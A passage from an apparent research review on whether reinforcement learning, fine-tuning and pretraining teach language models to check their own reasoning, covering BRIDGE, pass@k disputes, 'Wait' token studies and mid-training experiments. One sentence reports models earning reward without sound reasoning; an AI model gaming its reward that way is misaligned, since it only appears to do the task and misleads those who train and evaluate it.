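- Reflection tries to calculate a quantity too early, notices that a needed value is missing, and returns to it later. BRIDGE also inserts this with probability 0.1.

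In the third behaviour, the model notices that it cannot yet take a step. Despite the behaviour's name, the model isn't checking whether a step it has taken is right, so in the terms used here this is closer to backtracking than to self-verification.

The researchers tested BRIDGE on computer-generated problems from iGSM, which has school-style word problems, and the arithmetic part of PromptBench, which has chains of named values. SFT used 2,000 solutions for iGSM and 5,000 for PromptBench. The table shows accuracy before and after RL. Its last two columns are for harder problems, which required more operations on iGSM and contained more irrelevant facts on PromptBench.

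| Task and model | Plain SFT, before → after RL | BRIDGE, before → after RL | Harder problems, plain SFT + RL | Harder problems, BRIDGE + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM, Qwen 1.5B | 40.2% → 46.2% | 44.8% → 91.4% | 36.4% | 83.0% |
| iGSM, Qwen 3B | 38.0% → 57.2% | 59.2% → 89.6% | 47.4% | 83.6% |
| iGSM, Llama 1B | 29.6% → 31.0% | 40.4% → 64.6% | 24.0% | 44.8% |
| PromptBench, Qwen 1.5B | 13.6% → 37.8% | 2.2% → 55.2% | 29.0% | 41.0% |
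| PromptBench, Llama 1B | 12.6% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 47.6% | 18.8% | 39.8% |

BRIDGE also beat two methods that enlarged the SFT data by shuffling the facts in the questions or reordering the solution steps. On iGSM, those methods used four times as many examples.

On PromptBench, the models with BRIDGE were less accurate than those without it after SFT but more accurate after RL, so accuracy after SFT is a poor guide to accuracy after RL. The factor √(α(1 − α)) is unlikely to explain this result, because a model at 2.2% accuracy should have more groups with no correct rollout than a model at 13.6%. The cause must be either what the models learned from each useful update or skills that SFT had introduced but the models could not yet combine.

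Another test suggests that the mix of right and wrong rollouts is the less important factor. Cen and colleagues removed questions that the SFT model answered correctly in all or none of eight attempts. RL on the remaining questions did no better than ordinary RL. However, the filter controls the mix only at the start of training, because the model's accuracy on each question changes as it learns.

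On iGSM, inserting reflection and analysis into the examples with any non-zero probability beat leaving them out, but the size of that probability mattered little. This is roughly what the sampling argument predicts. Cen and colleagues used groups of 32, and a behaviour with a frequency of 10% appears at least once in 97% of such groups. RL can then adjust how often it appears. Cai and colleagues found that the amount mattered more in Countdown, where models did much worse with three dead ends in every example than with one.

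Reflection's contribution is harder to determine. Inserting any one behaviour alone increased the gain from RL for the small Qwen, but for Llama the gains were marginal. Breaking arithmetic into single operations also makes each calculation easier, which is useful with or without RL. BRIDGE is good evidence that SFT can prepare a model for RL, but it provides little evidence about self-verification in particular.

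### Whether RL builds new skills

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that RL only amplifies what a model already does. If they are right, any ability to check has to come from earlier training. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

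In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes the model find familiar solutions more reliably but lose some others. A model trained on traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

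A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem could guess the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model wrote at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems it solved less than 5% of the time. The researchers also selected correct solutions from 2,048 attempts at the hardest AIME questions, and these tended to be long and to re-examine earlier steps. The base model could therefore already check its earlier steps, but we can't tell how often it did so from a handful of selected solutions.

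Later work disputes both the measurements and the conclusion. Yang re-tested nine public RL models and found that only one met a statistical standard for a real crossover, and that one only narrowly. None met it after correction for multiple comparisons. Token limits could create, hide or reverse a crossover. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models did fall behind their base model, starting between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss.

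One of the two smaller models was ProRL, which its developers had trained for unusually long and presented as evidence that prolonged RL extends what a model can solve. Its training had uneven results on two AIME problems. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts, whereas ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

Yang traced the losses to 2–3% of problems, where the RL models had settled on a single wrong answer. The models nearly always finished these attempts normally, but any checking they did failed to correct the answer. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of correct working, they failed to recover on most of these problems. On average, RL improved accuracy on hard problems, which does not fit the idea that it simply gives up accuracy on hard problems to gain it on easy ones.

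Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling pass@k can hide new abilities. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 1, so further training on it cannot raise that score but can narrow the range of solutions. They followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. RL made some solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, using the −1 reward described above, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

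But a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Some of these "new" solutions may therefore have been rare ones that became more common.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues the opposite, that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reports a weak apparent counterexample, in which a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model improved on both measures during RL. Its pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of the 128 tested.

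A middle position is that RL improves familiar steps until long combinations of them become possible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) bases its account on how quickly the chance of success falls as chains of steps get longer. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 1.2% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 36%, without having learned any new kind of step. This account seems the most useful way to think about checking, since a check consists of simpler operations, such as recalculating and comparing, that a base model can often do already.

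### Recent evidence on checking

The clearest 2026 evidence on checking words such as "Wait" comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% and the average number of uses of "Wait" per response from 0.3 to 5.7.

To find out which changes mattered, the researchers let the base model write and used the RL model's token only where the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. In one solution, after the base model reached a total of 809, the RL model's "Wait" led into a check for double-counting. But in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, opening words and pauses such as "Wait" made up only 2.1% of the replacements, and three quarters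 were ordinary changes of wording.

Inserting "Wait" by rule lowered the base model's accuracy. Accuracy fell to 4.5% when the researchers forced the word wherever the model wrote a heading after a formula, and to 6.3% when they forced it whenever it was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Under the second rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL model used the word almost as often with far better results, so placement and what follows seem to matter more than frequency. But the rules were crude and could interrupt sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not test the RL model's checking words in isolation, at the points where it would have used them.

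RL might improve this timing by making the model better at deciding whether to accept an answer or try again. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate that decision from writing solutions. The reward gives both the same advantage, but a penalty for moving away from the starting model falls mostly on the solutions, because they contain far more tokens. This leaves the decisions freer to change. In their arithmetic experiments, better decisions accounted for most of RL's better results on new problems.

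Giving every part of a response the same advantage does not identify which part led to the reward. If the model reaches a correct answer by luck and stops without checking it, RL still rewards the decision to stop. This may explain why other experiments found less improvement in judgement. The tiny transformers mostly got better at proposing steps, but accepted more wrong ones. The Qwen model of Chen, Wang and colleagues got better at solving problems, but its verdicts did not improve as much.

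Bangera and Gupta tested whether errors became easier to detect in the model's activations during RL. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained probes to detect them at 13 checkpoints from the OLMo 2 run. For the main type of error, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear trend. The same kind of probe could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, but hardly at all during the reasoning. RL apparently changed how the model answered without making errors easier to detect in its activations.

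The earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of RL, so the experiment would have missed any change before then. Accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points over the period, which leaves little improvement to explain. A model can also act more often on a signal whose strength hasn't changed. During RL, the model in *Inherited, Not Invented* became more likely to write "Wait" after a planted error, but it may have been able to detect such errors all along.

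## What pretraining and mid-training teach

If RL mainly strengthens checks that a model already writes, the checks must come from earlier training. *DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek-AI published in January 2025, instead describes verification and reflection as habits that R1-Zero developed by itself during RL. DeepSeek-AI had trained R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using RL alone. Other researchers then looked for the same habits in base models, and some changed the data used to train models before RL to see whether RL would work better.

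### The "aha moment"

The "aha moment" comes from a trace that an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote while solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring the equation twice, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. In the part of the trace that the paper prints, the model repeats its first step but does not find a mistake.

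DeepSeek-AI also counted ten words that suggest reflection, chosen by three experts. They include "wait", "verify" and "check", as well as common words like "but" and "however". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000 of 10,400.

Responses also became much longer over the same period. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. After RL, average length was about eight times as great for both correct responses (up from 621 characters to 4,965) and wrong ones (up from 1,039 to 8,206). Longer text contains more of every common word, and DeepSeek-AI mentions no adjustment for length, so the five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words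 need not mean that they made up a larger share of the text. Length explains less of the rise in "wait", which was almost absent at first.

A higher limit on response length may also explain that rise. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. A token limit discourages long re-examinations, and the surge in "wait" came at about the same time as the change, so the word counts don't show whether the model developed a new habit or was responding to the new limit.

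The algorithm can also make responses longer. The original GRPO divides each response's update by its number of tokens. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token response but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Long wrong responses therefore receive a weaker penalty per token, and the model drifts towards them. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong responses became much shorter. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, so it is unclear whether this bias affected R1-Zero.

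### Reflection in base models

Liu and colleagues also tested whether base models reflect before any RL. They sampled eight responses to each of the 500 questions at each of ten temperature settings, for a total of 40,000 responses per model. They searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", but left out "wait" because it produced too many false matches. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the responses separately, and a question counted only if both methods found reflection in at least one of its eight responses.

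Each method made mistakes that the other could catch. The phrase search flagged an instruction to "increase k and check again", which describes a procedure rather than checking earlier work. GPT-4o-mini flagged a response that rejected 496 because it is not a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492. Liu and colleagues treat that as a false positive, but it closely resembles the comparisons that Gandhi and colleagues counted as verification in Countdown.

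Nearly all the base models they tested produced some reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. This model matters most to the dispute because R1-Zero started from it. It was also the least likely to answer a question without a prompt template, which suggests that it had seen little chat-style training data. (The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without one, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their pretraining included questions joined to answers.)

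The model proposes a check in only one of the three printed examples from DeepSeek-V3-Base, where it suggests seeing "if we made an error" and verifying the conditions of the problem again. In another, it writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and restarts, which is backtracking. In the remaining example, "Aha!" only introduces a new identity. The examples show that the model could write this kind of text before RL, but not that its checks worked.

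Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when they contained reflection, but they did not test this in the base models. They took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

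This is the same-question form of Behavioural Lift, so it too can mislead if a model reflects more in attempts that are already going badly. Easy questions also push the result towards no difference. R1-Zero solves about 90% or more of MATH problems at every level of difficulty, and if all 100 responses to a question are right, those with reflection can't score higher than those without. Liu and colleagues add that reflection may still have helped the model explore during training, which this comparison would not detect.

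These habits plausibly come from the pretraining data. *DeepSeek-R1* states in an appendix that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text deliberately added. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the mathematics and code exposed the model to a large amount of worked reasoning. According to the appendix, this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from, which is close to the view of the paper's critics.

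Model families also differ in the phrases they use when reflecting. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 models tended to write "double-check" and "check again", Llama models often wrote "think again", and DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate" or "verify again". Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the text each family learned from. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) argues that if a model reflects before its first round of RL, the appearance of reflection can't define an aha moment.

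### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied RL directly to a base model that rarely used the word. Median accuracy gains on the MATH-500 test set were 42.9 points, but the word stayed rare in 17 cases. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, although their base models had not used it.

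| Model and training | MATH-500, before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B, RL from the base model | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

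The Olmo 3 rows show the timing most clearly. The word became about 100 times more frequent during mid-training, when the data included thinking traces. Such traces may also explain the exception in the third row. Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data, but its developers have not said whether that data contained thinking traces.

However, mid-training changed much more than Olmo 3's use of "wait". Before mid-training, the model solved one MATH-500 problem in a thousand, so it barely produced solutions in which the word could appear. The mid-training data also contained mathematics, code and worked answers. The comparison therefore shows that the model picked up "wait" during mid-training, but not which documents it came from.

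A model can check its work without writing "wait". Qwen2.5 base models almost never write the word, but they do write "double-check" and "check again", and Gandhi and colleagues found frequent verification in one of them. *Inherited, Not Invented* searched for some substitutes, such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", and found that none had replaced "wait" after RL. The search would miss a correction made without any such phrase, like a bare "not 28".

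Labels from a language model can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by counting revisions that human experts don't. Human experts and two language models labelled 60 sentences from the Olmo 3 base model and its RL version. By the human labels, the share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% in the RL version. By one model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because that model labelled many of the base model's sentences as revisions and the humans labelled almost none that way. The other model roughly agreed with the humans. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to be careful with any claim that base models already reflect if it relies on a single model's labels that nobody has compared with human ones.

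RL does not always make a word more frequent when the base model already uses it. In Olmo 3, the developers' recipe raised the rate of "wait" to 1.58 times the base rate after 400 steps, but a different GRPO recipe from the same base lowered it to 0.81 times. In another test, a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait," wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of RL, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, but it did not write the word once in 3 million tokens. The word also disappeared when the token limit was higher. "Wait," mainly opened sentences here, so there was little reason for RL to preserve it. A word that introduced useful checks might have remained more common.

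### Recovering from errors during pretraining

Counting unprompted reflections misses a model's ability to check its work when prompted. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* measured this ability at 40 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2, across models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The test uses both planted errors and the model's own mistakes, with "Wait," as the cue to continue.

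The six tasks were two versions of GSM8K, the general reasoning set BIG-Bench Hard, the trivia set TriviaQA, and two programming tasks from CruxEval. In one CruxEval task, the model predicts a short program's output, and in the other it finds an input that would produce a given output. Across the 240 pairs of checkpoint and task (40 checkpoints, six tasks), the model recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 pairs and from its own mistake at least once in 154.

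A checkpoint meets the "at least once" standard with a single success, which is a success rate of only 0.011% on the 9,070 cases in the planted-error version of GSM8K. The sets of the models' own mistakes are much smaller, from 41 to 988 questions, but luck can still produce a single success. A model with a 0.5% chance of guessing the right answer to each question has a 97% chance of at least one success over 712 questions, the size of one BIG-Bench Hard set, and a 19% chance over 41, the size of one TriviaQA set. On a question with two options, a model that has just given the wrong answer succeeds by switching. The 231 and 154 pairs therefore show that recovery was possible before RL, but not that it was common or came from finding the error. The 86 pairs in which a checkpoint never recovered from its own mistakes are more informative, since the model failed on every question in the set.

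The trend over pretraining is stronger evidence. For each task, the researchers correlated accuracy with the logarithm of pretraining compute, where 1 means a perfect straight-line rise and 0 means no linear trend. The last column replaces accuracy with the rate at which models pointed out their mistakes in words, whether or not they fixed them.

| Task | Accuracy, planted errors | Accuracy, own mistakes | Pointing out own mistakes |
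|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval, find the input | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, predict the output | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The often-quoted average of 0.76 applies only to planted errors, and the average for the models' own mistakes is less than half that. With more pretraining, OLMo 2 became steadily more likely to say that its answer was wrong, but its ability to correct the answer improved much less consistently. On the CruxEval task of finding an input, the larger models also began to point out their mistakes before they could correct them.

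Part of the gap between the two kinds of error comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, which removed any question the model learned to solve during pretraining and left an unusually hard set. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the improvement, since accuracy that rises steadily from 0.1% to 1% can produce a correlation near 1.

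A model that has seen more text is also better at mathematics, which alone could raise its accuracy after a planted error. One small checkpoint, after 38 billion tokens of pretraining, wrote "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number. Let's solve this step by step." Its success then depended on solving the problem from scratch. On GSM8K, right answers that mentioned the error became more common with compute (0.86), while right answers that did not mention it showed no trend (0.01). Both should have become more common if models were simply ignoring the faulty work. Noticing the error and being able to solve the problem probably both mattered.

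To measure the effect of the cue, the researchers compared "Wait," with no cue at all and with a cue that gave the error away, "Wait, I made a mistake". Let e be the share of cases in which the model acknowledged an error after "Wait,". Accuracy then closely followed

$$e\,A_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,A_{\text{silent}}$$

A_told is accuracy when the cue reveals the error, and A_silent is the share of right answers that mention no error when there is no cue. If e = 0.4, A_told = 0.6 and A_silent = 0.2, accuracy after "Wait," should be 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36. The fit suggests that once a model had acknowledged an error, for whatever reason, it did about as well as if it had been told about the error. More pretraining increased e, but without error-free traces for comparison, a higher e could mean better detection or just a greater tendency to acknowledge errors.

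During RL, no one supplies the cue "wait" for the model. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model writes the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and that the models later trained from it never write it. Although OLMo 2 could often respond to the cue, further training did not give it the habit of cueing itself, at least not with that word.

The verification components that Lee and colleagues found in their base model and the token-replacement experiment on Qwen3-4B both fit this distinction between being able to check and starting a check. They suggest that a base model has much of what it needs to check its work, and that later training mostly affects when it checks. Neither result shows how well it checks.

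### Training Llama on more mathematics before RL

Studies of existing checkpoints can't show what would have happened with different data. A more direct test is to train a weak base model on additional text and then apply the same RL. Gandhi and colleagues did this with rewritten web pages before training on Countdown. Liu and colleagues also started from Llama-3.2-3B, but used ordinary mathematics problems instead of Countdown. They further pretrained one version on web pages from FineMath, and another on FineMath and then NuminaMath, a set of problems joined to their solutions. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks.

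| Base model | Average before RL | Average after RL | MATH-500 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| With FineMath | 6.0% | 14.8% | 38.0% |
| With FineMath and NuminaMath | 0.1% | 20.7% | 50.0% |

The version that scored lowest before RL scored highest after it. Its low starting score was probably due to the prompt rather than a lack of mathematical ability, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a much stronger model, scored 0.0% with one template and 38.2% with none. As in the BRIDGE experiments, accuracy before RL was a poor predictor of accuracy after it.

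Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to mathematical knowledge. They did not measure whether either set of added text made Llama check its work more, and they did not train a version on the same amount of non-mathematical text. The experiment shows that pretraining can prepare Llama for RL, but it provides no evidence that verification is the reason.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem on a much larger scale in *OctoThinker*. They first trained the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with the same GRPO settings on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer as it improved. Llama typically began with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It gained little on most benchmarks and got worse on GSM8K.

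They then mid-trained Llama for 20 billion tokens on different data mixtures and repeated the RL. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a web corpus that a language model had cleaned up, led to large gains after RL, while a version of FineMath, another web corpus, led to small gains and did not stop the repetition.

This seems to conflict with the improvement Liu and colleagues got from FineMath, but the two teams also used different prompts and versions of GRPO. Wang and colleagues started with a bare "Question" and "Answer" template, whereas Liu and colleagues used one that asked the model to reason before answering. When Wang and colleagues switched to a template like Liu's in a later experiment, response length became much more stable. Some of the apparent effect of the data may therefore depend on how the prompt asks for an answer.

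The experiment most relevant to self-verification replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and worked answers. After RL, models trained with short answers in the mix did no better than those trained on web text alone, but models trained with long reasoning traces did much better. Wang and colleagues had expected the long traces to help because they may contain reflection and backtracking. The long traces also made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and jumps in response length. Raising the token limit in stages, from 2,048 to 4,096 and then to 8,192, largely fixed this.

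But those two sets differed in source as well as length. The long traces answered questions from collections similar to the benchmarks, while the short answers came from miscellaneous web documents. In a later test, Wang and colleagues found that this kind of similarity had a large effect on results after RL.

The final models give a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then split the training into three branches of 20 billion tokens each. In every branch, 30% of the data was questions with answers, nearly all from collections that resembled the benchmarks. One branch had long traces, another had short answers, and the third had both. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks, before RL.

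| 3-billion-parameter base model | Average before RL |
|---|---|
| Original Llama | 10.6% |
| After the first 200 billion tokens | 21.7% |
| Long traces | 23.5% |
| Short answers | 25.5% |
| Both | 27.3% |

After RL, the long-trace model was on a par with Qwen2.5-3B and the other two were only slightly behind, though the paper's main text shows these results as curves, without final scores. The long-trace model had scored lowest of the three before RL. At 1 billion parameters, however, it finished slightly below the others. Long traces may therefore help, but a model trained only on short answers in its last branch also nearly caught up with Qwen. Most of the improvement seems to come from the large amount of good mathematical text that all three models shared.

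The main text of *OctoThinker* reports accuracy and response length but does not measure verification. Others have still cited it as evidence about verification. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says it showed that the difference between Qwen and Llama was whether the base model already corrected itself. *OctoThinker*'s results are compatible with this hypothesis, which Gandhi and colleagues proposed, but they would have been the same if Llama had instead lacked mathematical knowledge or the habit of working through a problem before answering.

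The two experiments on Llama also used very different amounts of text. The rewritten web pages in the Countdown study came to 8.3 million tokens, whereas each OctoThinker model was trained on 220 billion, over 26,000 times as many. With so much added text, nearly every skill the model uses in mathematics could have improved, which makes it hard to tell how much of OctoThinker's gain came from learning verification.

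### Mid-training without examples of checking

A small, fully controlled experiment shows that mid-training can help RL even when the data contains no obvious checks. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated word problems, whose difficulty depends on the number of arithmetic operations. The paper's example solution defines and calculates each quantity in turn, without going back over any of them.

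The models first learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Some then went through mid-training on problems closer to those in RL. With total compute held fixed, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, which were well beyond the range of the pretraining data.

A program scored each solution by converting it into a graph of quantities and their dependencies, and accepted it only if every step and the final answer were right. This removes most lucky guesses, but the program does the verification, not the model. Zhang and colleagues also found that rewarding correct steps reduced cases where a model earned its reward without sound reasoning, but this reward also came from outside the model. None of these results measures whether the model could judge its own work.

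Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on how much early exposure RL needs. They varied how often pretraining included very simple problems in a second setting, such as schools instead of zoos. With none, or with 0.1%, RL did not teach the model to solve problems in that setting. With 1%, the model learned to solve even those with 20 operations. This resembles the argument that RL can strengthen a behaviour only if it already appears occasionally. But a new setting involves vocabulary and facts, and a habit of checking could need a different amount of exposure.

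The same study found that the difficulty of the RL problems mattered as much as the earlier training. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but only when the RL problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. A developer who compares two kinds of mid-training data using a single set of RL problems may therefore be measuring how well the difficulty suits each model.

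Mid-training can also remove a model's habit of re-examining its reasoning. *$R^3$* (2026), a study of robots that reason in words before acting, compared a model's reasoning on the same 30 scenes after each stage of training. Backtracking or re-examination appeared 5 times in the base model, 0 times after mid-training and once after the RL that followed. The base model often second-guessed itself and sometimes got stuck in loops, while mid-training made its reasoning short and reliable. RL then made the model plan more but restored little of the backtracking. These counts are too small to estimate a rate, but the drop after mid-training is consistent with the idea that mid-training teaches whatever style its data contains.

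## Teaching verification with worked examples before RL

Priming needs far less data than mid-training, often a few thousand traces, so researchers can control what each trace contains. The traces usually come from a stronger model, a search, or the model's own attempts. These sources differ in what produces the checks and what ensures their verdicts are right.

| Source of the traces | Who writes the checks | What ensures that the verdicts are right |
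|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | The stronger model | Usually only a test of the final answer |
| A search | A program, or researchers who rewrite the search as prose | The known answer, which shows which branches fail |
| The model's own attempts | Another model, or the model itself | A filter that discards wrong verdicts |

### Traces from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on traces that a stronger model wrote. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. The traces included checks that R1 wrote as part of its ordinary reasoning. The team selected traces based on their final answers, so a trace could qualify even if some of its checks reached the wrong verdict.

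To find out what the student model learns from such traces, the researchers took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them in various ways. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the student on each version, and another copy on traces with wrong final answers. The averages below cover four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
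|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. The random-digit result goes further than the Countdown experiments with wrong solutions, where the checks could still be right. When most digits in a trace are random, a comparison such as "43 is not 32" usually makes no sense, yet the student still improved.

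But the content did matter. Correct traces raised the average by 9.6 points, while traces with 70% random digits raised it by only 5.3, so randomizing the digits removed almost half of the gain. The smaller differences are uncertain. AIME has only 30 questions, and three of them account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost when the traces had wrong final answers.

Words such as "wait" were neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain. The student kept about two thirds of the gain when its training examples contained no such words. When the researchers instead deleted two thirds of the reasoning steps, the student used these words 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell to 53.5%.

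This experiment did not include RL, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on nonsensical checks would be a good starting point for RL. The student could already solve 84.8% of MATH-500, so it may have needed to learn only when to reconsider a step. A weaker model may depend more on the checks making sense.

Cai and colleagues used a stronger model in a more controlled way. They had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rewrite correct solutions to MATH problems, adding one mistake, a remark pointing it out, and a return to the correct path. The remark is easy to get right because the model planted the mistake itself. After priming on these rewritten solutions and further training, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 25.7%, compared with 20.8% after priming on the original solutions. However, the stronger model did not rewrite the solutions used for comparison, so its style of explanation may have contributed to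 the difference.

### Search turned into text

A search can supply both failures and successes for the same problem. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and spends more effort on the promising branches. At each point they expanded, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct proposed eight next steps and completed the solution 16 times from each. The share of completions that matched the known answer became the step's initial score. To choose where to search next, the method picked the step with the highest value of

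$$Q + P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here Q is the step's current score, P is the probability the model gives the step, N is the number of visits to the point before it, and n is the number of visits to the step. Suppose N = 16. A step with Q = 0.75, P = 0.5 and n = 9 gets 0.95, while one with Q = 0.5, P = 0.3 and n = 1 gets 1.1. The search tries the second step next, despite its lower score, because it has visited that step only once.

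Kim and colleagues turned a tree into a trace by following a branch to a wrong answer, going back to the last point it shared with a successful branch, and continuing from there to the right answer. They then rewrote the sequence in natural language, adding phrases that express reflection and backtracking. This produced about 36,000 traces, which they used to prime Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Stage | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
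|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8% | 37.5% | 10.0% |
| After SFT | 69.6% | 55.0% | 13.3% |
| After RL | 81.8% | 64.4% | 30.0% |

RL added most of the improvement on MATH-500 and AIME, whereas SFT added most of it on AMC, another American competition. Kim and colleagues also primed a second model on the same problems without the search and then trained it with RL, and it did worse. That comparison is more informative than the gain over the starting model, because the starting model's score depends on the evaluation. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same Llama model at 23.3% on AIME 2024, more than twice the 10.0% in the table.

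The known answer guarantees that a rejected branch failed, but the model won't have that answer when it solves new problems. In Countdown, the question contains the target, so the model can repeat the check. In mathematics, a trace may reject a solution without identifying the mistake. The model can then learn to write a rejection at that point without learning to recognise the mistake.

*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) describes self-backtracking, a method that teaches a model to decide when to go back without requiring an explanation. Its training data combines complete solutions with partly correct examples, so that the model learns when and where to return. Each example shows a single step back, but the model can repeat the decision to return further. On new problems, the method uses these decisions to guide a search, without an outside checker or reward model. It then trains the model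 on the results of these searches instead of using RL.

### How much backtracking to show

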